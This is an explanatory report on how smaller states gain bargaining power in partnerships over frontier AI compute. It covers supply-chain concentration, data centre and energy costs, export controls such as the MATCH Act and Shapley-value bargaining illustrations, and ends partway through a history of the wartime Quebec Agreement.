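# Partnerships between states and firms in frontier AI compute, and how smaller partners gain influence in them

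## What frontier AI compute needs and who supplies it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies build and run these models on specialised chips. A single data centre can hold hundreds of thousands of them and needs a correspondingly large supply of electricity. The chips, data centres and electricity are together called compute. No single country produces all of it. A typical AI chip is designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, using Dutch machines and South Korean memory, and its data centre may be in Texas or the United Arab Emirates.

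Governments and firms therefore form partnerships over compute. The lead state is the one whose law governs the frontier developers, usually the United States. A smaller partner is a state that takes part in a programme it could not run alone. The London policy institute Chatham House notes, for example, that the United Arab Emirates relies on the United States, the chip designer Nvidia and OpenAI to build Stargate UAE, a very large data centre. The US-led Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, when the Washington think tank Brookings described it in *Middle power AI agency* (2026). What a smaller partner can get from these arrangements depends largely on what it supplies and how many others supply the same thing.

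### Chips

The supply chain starts with chip design, which Nvidia dominates. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Three other American companies, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the rest. China's main designer is Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from the leading Taiwanese factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

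Most of these designers own no chip factories. They send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to form the circuits on silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines. TSMC then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

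How narrow is each step? Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts them on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of supplier i. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home state | Leading share | HHI |
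|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Gallium production | Chinese refiners | China | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
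| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |

The cloud row looks competitive only because the index counts firms. For developers of frontier models, the index stays near 500 when Akimitsu counts by firm but passes 5,500 in 2026 when the count is by home country. The count by country matters more to a foreign government, because a customer unhappy with one American cloud company can move to another, but the same US licensing rules apply to both.

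The scarcest step also changes over time. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American chip designers bought over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating). More dies alone would therefore not have yielded more AI chips that year. This gave South Korea's memory makers a stronger position than a list of suppliers would suggest, though that position could weaken once memory production catches up.

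Chips contain only tiny amounts of gallium, but a supplier can stop their production by refusing to sell it. Charging more would gain the supplier little, because even if gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only about 0.1%. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu adds that the concentration of supply has little to do with geology, since gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores. Other states could build refineries, given time and money.

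### Data centres, electricity and capital

Engineers measure large data centres by the power they draw. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* currently puts the cost of building a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and other overheads, fewer servers fit and the cost drops to about $30 billion. Newer chips may raise the cost. Foxconn estimates $47 billion per gigawatt for a data centre using Nvidia's latest generation, Vera Rubin, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

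Owning and running such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model of a typical American facility. Most of that is the price of the hardware spread over its working life, so the annual cost would be about $13 billion if the chips lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Electricity makes up roughly $0.6 billion, or 7% of the $8.5 billion, calculated from the model's inputs of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation and a 14% overhead for cooling and the like.

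Cheap power by itself is therefore a modest attraction, much weaker than power that is available soon. According to figures Akimitsu collects, a new generator in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. Data centres go up faster. Among the large sites in Epoch AI's 2025 hub, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

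Analysts disagree about how much bargaining power this gives an energy-rich state. Chatham House thinks energy may be the input that could give middle powers the most leverage, citing the Gulf states' cheap fuel and the cool climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks the United States will probably meet its own demand, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the power. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. That is only about a seventh of a gigawatt, and turbines pollute the local air, so the example doesn't show that the largest sites could be powered this way. It does suggest that the main benefit a host state offers is getting data centres running sooner, and that this offer loses value as American supply expands.

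Capital comes mostly from the United States too. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. By Epoch AI's count, the same five firms owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The European Union aims to raise a total of €30 billion in public and private money for up to seven "gigafactories", which are large AI computing sites. By Epoch AI's cost figures, that would pay for roughly one gigawatt of data centre capacity.

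It is less clear whether American firms need foreign money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the five firms' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, draw on reserves or find partners. According to an August analysis on the same page, based on Anthropic's build-out, financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A sovereign wealth fund that brings only money is therefore likely to face competition from banks and bond markets.

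Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to customs and production data that Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that puts the two countries' combined share higher, at about 90%. The difference may arise partly because Epoch AI tracks where the chips went, while the CNAS figure concerns who controls the computing power. An American company's data centre in Europe counts towards Europe's total only in Epoch AI's data.

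### Research talent and permission

Skilled researchers are the most mobile input. The United States attracts them with leading universities and very high pay, although Chatham House warns that tighter visa policies threaten this supply. China trains large numbers at home and offers incentives to those who return from abroad. Smaller states often train good researchers and then lose them. British universities and investors helped to form the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million, and British researchers then steadily moved to American employers. A state that offers its research institutes to a partnership therefore cannot guarantee that the researchers will stay.

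The last input is legal permission, since governments can use export controls to license or forbid the supply of a technology to foreigners. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some of its rules also cover semiconductor equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. It has changed the rules often, tightening them in 2023, extending them to another Nvidia chip in April 2025 and loosening them later that year. US restrictions also affect allies. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models from all users.

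Permission matters even to a country with strong industries. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. Brookings points out that the project's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so will remain exposed to US jurisdiction. Japanese engineering and factory data give the project something to bargain with, but not an independent supply of chips.

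### Training and inference

A state that asks for "compute" may want it for training or for inference. In training, a model learns patterns from a vast amount of data, which produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Inference uses those weights to answer requests. Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run takes about 10²⁶ calculations and a single chatbot reply about 10¹⁴, so one training run takes as much computation as about a trillion replies.

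Developers use several times as much compute on experiments and models they never release as on a model's final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs took a small share of research computing at all three companies it examined. Frontier firms have to test many ideas at scale, while followers can skip some of that work by copying what succeeded. Inference is also expensive. Epoch AI attributes $2.7 billion of Anthropic's 2025 computing costs to inference and $4.1 billion to research and training.

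Training and inference also make different demands on a host. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes training clusters that need hundreds of megawatts and strain the local grid with rapid swings in power demand. Inference runs continuously and grows with the number of users. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a division of the world into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity for either.

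Most states need inference far more than training. A tax office or a cyber defence agency needs a model that works every day, but does not need to have trained it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that dependent states can realistically gain control over inference, deployment and data, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of developing the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, likewise advises middle powers to import frontier inference from several suppliers and keep less advanced capabilities at home. How much frontier inference a state needs depends on what it uses AI for. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* distinguishes tasks that "good enough" AI can handle from those that require frontier models, and notes that many national plans do not yet make this distinction.

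Inference requires a model's weights as well as chips, so a state can have chips on its territory and still lack access to frontier models. A government with its own data centre but no licence for a frontier model can run only open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. A state can also host a huge training cluster and collect rent and taxes from it, but have no right to use the model trained there.

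### What each party wants

The lead state wants capacity quickly and wants the chips and weights kept secure. It has reason to worry about diversion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, and trade data suggest some passed through Malaysia. Washington also wants its partners to align with it. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, telling recipients they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it.

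The firm wants electricity, building and environmental permits, paying customers and capital, and it can often look for these in several countries at once. Its interests only partly overlap with those of the lead state; for example, it may be glad to sell to a government that Washington regards as a security risk.

Smaller partners want access to models and chips, revenue from what they supply, and protection for their economy and security. Chatham House advises such states to trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access. Many also want a say in decisions that affect them, such as who may use a model and when a supplier may suspend service.

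Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers and memory to the American industry and buy its processors, models and cloud services. Brookings calls this mutual dependence a reason for restraint on all sides and warns these states against using their position to apply pressure. But the dependence is unequal. An American order can end foreign access to a model within days. If ASML stopped shipping lithography machines, factories could keep making chips for some time with the ones they already had, and US rules give Washington some control over the sale of such equipment. A smaller partner may therefore have more to lose from a quarrel, even if it supplies something the United States cannot make for itself.

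## Testing whether a contribution is hard to replace

A contribution is indispensable if losing it would stop or seriously delay a programme and the other parties could not replace it quickly. A state's contribution can be very large or expensive without being indispensable. A government can use five questions to examine its contribution before it bargains, and the lead state can use the same questions to decide how much that contribution is worth.

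1. Are there other suppliers?
2. How long would it take to replace the input?
3. What would the delay cost the lead state and its firms?
4. Can the state itself withhold the input, or can only a firm on its soil do so?
5. How soon will the advantage fade?

Counting suppliers is the easiest part of the test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The count is only useful if it includes every supplier the buyer could turn to. Akimitsu therefore measures each market at a single production step that buyers cannot work around. A state that calls itself the leading source of clean power in its region has defined the market too narrowly, because a data centre company can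 choose another region.

Even a monopoly can be temporary. Akimitsu's observation about gallium also holds for every mineral with reported reserves: refining is more concentrated than the deposits, so new investment can make it less concentrated. A realistic estimate of replacement time covers the period from the decision to replace the supplier until the substitute works reliably and in sufficient volume.

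A delay does more harm when the lead partner has small stocks and is in a hurry. Losing a year may do serious harm to a developer that thinks a rival is close behind, but the same interruption matters less if the developer has slowed down on purpose. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves. A supplier that interrupted deliveries during such a pause would have done less damage than usual.

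Governments most easily overlook the question of control. A firm may be irreplaceable, but its home state may have no legal power to stop its exports, or a foreign buyer may acquire it. Chatham House calls Britain's failure to keep DeepMind a major strategic loss and recommends that governments take powers to block such sales. Another government may also have authority over the firm's product, as in the Dutch case below.

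A supplier's advantage fades when rivals build capacity or engineers find a way to do without the input. Withholding the input can speed this up, since customers who have lost supply once will pay to avoid losing it again. Leicht advises middle powers to negotiate as early as they can, because he expects the terms they can get to worsen as AI grows in importance.

### How competition changes a partner's share

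The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, gives a rough idea of how much replaceability matters. It is a player's average added value over all orders of joining. One imagines the members joining a project one at a time, notes how much the project's value rises when a given member arrives, and repeats this for every possible order. In symbols, the share of member i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

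where n is the number of members, P is the group that joined before i, v is the value a group can produce, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

An invented project worth 100 needs a lead, a sole supplier of some component, and one site for the data centre. Two states offer equally good sites, A and B. The four members can join in 24 orders. Site A completes the project only if the lead and the supplier have already joined and site B has not. This happens in two of the 24 orders, so A's share is 2/24 of 100, or 8.3, and B's is the same. The lead completes the project in 10 orders: the six in which it comes last, and the four in which it comes third, after the supplier and one site. The lead's share is therefore 41.7, as is the supplier's.

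If only one site exists, the project needs all three members and each gets 33.3. The table adds a case with three sites.

| Possible sites | Lead | Sole supplier | Each site | All sites together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Adding a second site cuts the first site's share by three quarters, even though the project still needs a site just as much. The lead and the supplier gain what the sites lose. So whether others can offer the same contribution matters more for a smaller partner than how essential that contribution is.

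The two host states could also agree to negotiate as one. They would then count as one site and get 33.3 together, or 16.7 each, which is double what they get as competitors. Chatham House suggests this kind of pooling for the Gulf states and for the Nordic countries. The gain is smaller if a third site stays outside the bloc. The two members then get 8.3 together, or 4.2 each, compared with 3.3 for a state negotiating alone.

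The Shapley value is a benchmark for dividing a gain and does not predict what negotiators will agree on. It also treats a member as either present or permanently absent, but most inputs to AI can be replaced after some time and at some cost.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose that the lead could replace the sole supplier in three years. Each year of delay would cost it $20 billion, and building the replacement would cost $10 billion. The most it should concede to keep the supplier is then

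3 × $20 billion + $10 billion = $70 billion.

This figure is an upper limit, because if the supplier asks for more, the lead does better to refuse, accept the delay and build its own. The actual price will usually be lower, since the supplier also loses if the deal fails. It depends on what each side would have without an agreement (its outside option).

The limit falls once the lead begins replacing the supplier. If the lead spreads the $10 billion evenly over the three years, then after one year it faces two more years of delay and $6.7 billion of spending, so it should concede at most $46.7 billion. After two years the limit is $23.3 billion, and when the replacement is ready it is zero. Stockpiling a year's supply would also lower the starting limit, from $70 billion to $50 billion, because the lead would suffer only two years of delay.

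It can therefore make sense for the lead to start building a replacement while relations are still good, and large demands from the supplier give it a reason to do so. The supplier is best placed to obtain lasting commitments before that work begins.

The table applies the five questions to seven contributions and picks out the answers that matter most.

| Contribution | Main strength | Main weakness |
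|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | No other maker of EUV machines | US law also reaches ASML |
| Taiwanese fabrication | Its loss would stop most new AI chips | Taiwan depends on US support for its defence |
| South Korean memory | Memory is in short supply | An American firm makes it too |
| Japanese materials | Specialised products that chipmakers need constantly | Customers can fund alternatives |
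| Gulf capital and energy | The state controls both | Many other investors and sites |
| Nordic power | Cool climate | Small savings, similar sites elsewhere |
| UK testing expertise | The state employs the testers | Developers can release models without them |

### Dutch lithography

The Dutch contribution is the hardest to get from another supplier, since ASML has no competitor in EUV machines. The company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and bought from 5,100 suppliers, according to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*. A competitor would have to match the machine and rebuild much of this supplier network.

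ASML is also concentrated in the Netherlands. Its *2025 tax report* puts 53% of its workforce and 70% of its research staff there. The Dutch parent company owns 95% of the patents, and ASML assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. The Dutch government can therefore stop most exports by refusing a licence.

Refusing to maintain machines would hurt customers sooner than a ban on new sales, which would mainly stop them from expanding. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate machines and swap parts. The best evidence on the effects comes from China, where more than 300 ASML systems operate. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough of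 ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for three years of expansion, but without maintenance the factories' yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

ChinaTalk is less sure that a service ban would work so well. Most of the engineers who maintain these machines in China are Chinese and would stay if ASML left, and local companies can make some of the parts. A Dutch ban aimed at American factories would probably face the same difficulty, because 19% of ASML's staff work in the United States.

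The greatest weakness of the Dutch position is that Washington can also decide where the machines go. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over certain foreign products made with American technology, and ChinaTalk notes that all of these chipmaking tools depend on such technology to some extent. In October 2023 Washington began restricting ASML's shipments of two DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. ASML then struggled to obtain licences in both countries, and Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty. The Netherlands regained formal control over licensing by agreeing to decide much as Washington wanted. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models and copied the relevant American wording into its own rules, as the Croatian news site tportal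 reported in *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

A bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would go further. It would give allied countries that make chip tools 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that, officials would have to claim authority over the allies' machines directly, restrict the use of essential components already under US jurisdiction, or do both. The items covered include foreign products with "more than zero percent" controlled American content, so even a minor American part could bring a product under the bill. The controls would end after five years unless Congress renewed them.

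The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and in November 2026 lawmakers were considering whether to add it to the annual defence legislation. The Dutch government called the bill's reach beyond US borders unacceptable. Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union. China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, though the company expects only about 20% for 2026. ASML's chief financial officer estimated that a full ban on servicing in China would cut total revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%.

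Allies have resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would end the same way, because the United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, both have tacitly accepted its authority in some smuggling cases, and the pipeline mattered more to Europe's security than sales to China do.

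The dispute concerns exports to a rival of the United States, so we cannot infer from it how Washington would react if the Netherlands refused machines to TSMC or Intel. Apparently, the Netherlands could stop ASML's exports by refusing licences, and the United States could stop its production by cutting off components. The Netherlands therefore seems better able to avoid being excluded from a partnership than to force large concessions. Its position would be stronger if the rest of the EU joined in, since Washington would then have more to lose from a quarrel.

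### Taiwanese fabrication, South Korean memory and Japanese materials

Losing Taiwan would hurt the lead more than losing any other partner, because most new AI chips would stop arriving. But Taiwan's government would find it hard to threaten to cut off the supply. Chatham House points to the risk of instability between China and Taiwan, and a 1979 US law commits Washington to keep supplying the island with arms. Refusing to sell chips to the US would therefore put Taiwan's own defence at risk. Taiwan's importance to the industry is more useful as a reason for others to protect it than as a threat. That reason will weaken somewhat as TSMC builds factories abroad, including in Arizona.

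South Korea's position depends on how much memory the American firm Micron can make. If Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung could each meet the lead's whole demand, each would have a share of 3.3, like the three interchangeable sites in the example above. The South Korean government could use export licences to control both of its firms and bargain as one supplier, but this would raise their joint share only from 6.7 to 8.3. If Micron could not make enough for the project, South Korea would become necessary and its share would rise to 33.3. The shortage of 2025 brought South Korea closer to being necessary, and new factories would make it easier to replace again.

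Japanese companies are leading makers of many chipmaking materials, such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on which lithography machines print patterns. Factories use up these materials, unlike machines, so an interruption in supply affects production as soon as stocks run out.

Japan has a policy of holding such positions, which it calls "strategic indispensability". A proposal by the governing Liberal Democratic Party in December 2020 made the phrase prominent and paired it with "strategic autonomy". Autonomy means depending less on other countries for essential goods, while indispensability means having more fields in which other countries depend on Japan. The government's National Security Strategy of December 2022 adopted both ideas, aiming to make Japan more self-reliant and to secure an advantage and indispensability in technology. The Economic Security Promotion Act of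 the same year provides some of the means by allowing the government to subsidise the supply of designated critical goods, including semiconductors, support research on critical technologies, and keep sensitive patents secret. Another means is ownership, as when a state-backed fund, the Japan Investment Corporation, bought the photoresist maker JSR in 2024.

This kind of leverage can wear out. In July 2019, for example, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea, during a wider political dispute. This showed that Japan could control the supply, but it also led the South Korean government and its chipmakers to pay for domestic production and look for other sources. Japan lifted the measures in March 2023.

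Japan still depends on American chips and models despite its strength in materials. Chatham House describes Japan's AI strategy as hedging, since the country also pays for Japanese-language models for government services.

### Gulf capital and energy, and Nordic power

Gulf governments own large investment funds and have great influence over energy supply, so they control where the money and electricity go. But developers can also get money from other investors and electricity from other places. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, is helping to build a very large AI campus in France with Nvidia, according to Chatham House. The project shows that Gulf money can move between partners, and that developers can use it at a European site instead of a Gulf one.

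The United Arab Emirates still obtained good terms. According to Chatham House, it combined capital, energy and its geopolitical position to become the first international partner in the US Stargate programme and gain access to advanced models. This combination is harder to match than any one of its parts. Many funds can invest a few billion dollars and many regions have spare power, but few governments can offer both and approve construction quickly.

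Money gives an investor influence until it has paid, and afterwards only through its contractual rights, whereas supplying electricity gives the host some influence for as long as the data centre runs. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States, which would give the Gulf more influence. If Ostrovsky is right about American supply, the Gulf's advantage could fade within a few years.

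The Nordic countries' cool climate is worth little by itself. Even if it eliminated all cooling overhead, a site's annual cost would fall by less than 1%, according to Epoch AI's figures. A grid connection available next year is a better offer and harder for a competitor in Canada or Texas to copy quickly. Sweden and Finland could bargain jointly, but they would still be one option among several.

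### Testing expertise

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A state without chips or spare power can build this kind of expertise, which is cheap compared with a data centre. The government employs the testers, so it can decide whom they work for, at least while they stay in their jobs.

Other governments have similar bodies, and in 2024 Belfield listed an international network of them with members from ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore, and from the EU. Private evaluators also compete with these institutes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced that the company would embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its internal systems. This suggests that demand for testers is growing, but also that a developer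 can choose among them. British testers may be better than the others, in which case replacing them would make the testing worse but would not stop it.

Britain's weakest point is its limited ability to delay a release. If a developer may release a model without British approval, withdrawing British testers will not delay it. Belfield describes a possible "release gate", under which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. Developers could not then skip testing. A smaller partner may gain more influence from a rule that makes its tests a condition of release than from a larger testing budget.

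Testers' expertise also fades unless they keep working with new models, so they need early access, which the lead's firms control. The UK therefore needs the access it is asking for in order to maintain its contribution. It can reduce this dependence by developing test methods and facilities that others cannot easily reproduce, and by sharing findings that the developers would have missed.

### Whether compute will keep its value

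Most of these contributions are useful because they help to produce compute, so they lose some of their value if developers can make better models without much more of it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to its internal data. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That is less than outsiders had assumed, and below Ostrovsky's rough figure for a frontier training run.

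Several researchers have estimated how fast algorithms improve, usually as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), on data from 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | about 6 times |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16–60 times |

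The highest estimate covers only the most efficient models of 2023–2025 and includes the improvements developers make after initial training, while the lowest covers initial training alone. Even on the middle estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A state that controls chips can therefore delay others in reaching today's level, but not for very long. This applies to both the lead state's export controls and a smaller partner's components. Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that the case for his proposals to govern AI through compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

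Part of Kaplan's evidence shows that initial training is a poor guide to a model's ability, not that compute hardly matters. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback, but this stage also uses chips.

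Anthropic still treats compute as scarce. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and his colleague Sam McCandlish described it as an important basis for research and development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Researchers need chips to find better algorithms, and AI systems now do some of the searching. When Anthropic examined its internal platform, more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once, Infobae reported in *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A company with such agents can turn additional chips directly into additional research.

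Many algorithms also work better at larger scale. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. In such cases, a better algorithm makes a large supply of compute more valuable.

Inference adds to the demand for compute. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving on a task as they use more compute on it, even beyond the amount used per task in training. A government with few chips may therefore get worse answers on difficult problems than a rival with the same model.

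How much a partner gains from withholding compute depends on what the lead partner uses it for. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires several times more compute than the last, so American developers could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that each step needs ten times as much. A developer that lost a tenth of its compute would then fall back by less than a twentieth of a step. If it used that compute for inference, however, it could answer roughly a tenth fewer requests and might lose revenue in proportion. A host state with 10% of a company's chips can therefore disrupt the company's business far more than its research. A supplier of lithography or memory is in a stronger position, because a long interruption would slow growth in the whole supply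 of compute.

Leicht suggests that some contributions could gain value as AI becomes cheaper. He argues that when intelligence is abundant, progress depends more on whatever remains scarce, such as factories, robots and industrial data. The United States would then want access to German or Japanese industry, because the same AI model is worth more to an alliance that can build more things with it. But AI may also help the United States expand its own factories, which would reduce its need for partners. Leicht acknowledges this possibility but thinks comparative advantage gives allies a good chance of keeping their niches. By the same reasoning as in the delay example, German and Japanese industry keeps its value for as long as factories take years to build, even with AI.

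## What contributions bought smaller partners in earlier programmes

The United States has led several large programmes in which allies supplied money, materials or technology and received rights in return. Three are old enough to judge by their results: the wartime atomic bomb, the F-35 fighter and the International Space Station. For each, the useful questions are what the smaller partner gave, what written rights it received, and what it still had ten years later.

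### The atomic bomb

In 1941 Britain knew more than the United States about how to make an atomic bomb. Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The government's MAUD committee concluded in July 1941 that such a weapon was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to start a full-scale programme. President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October. The British replied coolly, because they thought they were ahead and doubted the Americans could keep the work secret.

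Britain probably had its best chance to bargain before late 1942. By then the American atomic bomb programme had far more money and staff, and Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, reckoned that his country was doing 90% of the work. In December, according to the encyclopedia entry *Quebec Agreement*, Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only the information it could use during the war, even if this delayed the American project.

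Churchill spent months trying to reverse the decision, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed a new agreement in Quebec. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), justifies pooling the two countries' work on the grounds that it would produce a bomb sooner. It adds that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources, so the United States was bearing a far greater expense. The main terms were:

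- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give others information about it without the other's consent.
- The US president would decide what share Britain should have in any industrial or commercial benefits after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the work.

Britain thus obtained a veto over a weapon while paying only a small part of its cost, but its commercial future depended on what the president considered fair. The agreement also limited what Britain could learn. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange findings freely. But information about large plants required separate arrangements and the committee's approval, according to papers published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

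About two dozen scientists from the British mission went to the Los Alamos laboratory, and others worked on separating uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, later described their help as useful but not vital. He also thought that without Britain's early interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. If he was right, Britain made its most valuable contribution before it had secured any agreement in return.

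Canada and Belgium controlled uranium. Canada's government took over the Eldorado company, which had a mine in the far north and a refinery in Ontario that also processed ore from the Belgian Congo. Canada also hosted a joint laboratory with Britain in Montreal. It did not sign the Quebec Agreement but got a seat on the committee. A letter held by the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) records that Churchill suggested adding the Canadian minister C. D. Howe and that Roosevelt accepted.

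The Montreal Laboratory proved more useful to Canada than its seat on the Combined Policy Committee. The laboratory's staff moved to Chalk River, Ontario, where in September 1945 they started the first nuclear reactor outside the United States, and Canada went on to design its own power reactors. Canada's uranium sales were less secure, and many of its mines closed after the United States declined in 1959 to extend its purchases.

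The richest uranium ore came from a Congolese mine owned by the Belgian company Union Minière. The company's director had shipped about 1,200 tonnes to New York in 1940, and the American atomic bomb programme bought it two years later. In 1944 Belgium gave the United States and Britain first claim on its uranium for several years. In return, the two countries promised that Belgium could take part on equitable terms if they used the ore to produce commercial energy. Belgium then waited about a decade for much of the benefit. It negotiated extra payments for the ore in 1951 and a civil nuclear agreement with Washington in 1955. By then, high official prices had set off a uranium rush in the American West, and the Congo was becoming less important.

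Britain lost its rights soon after the war. Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, which had been misfiled among naval papers.

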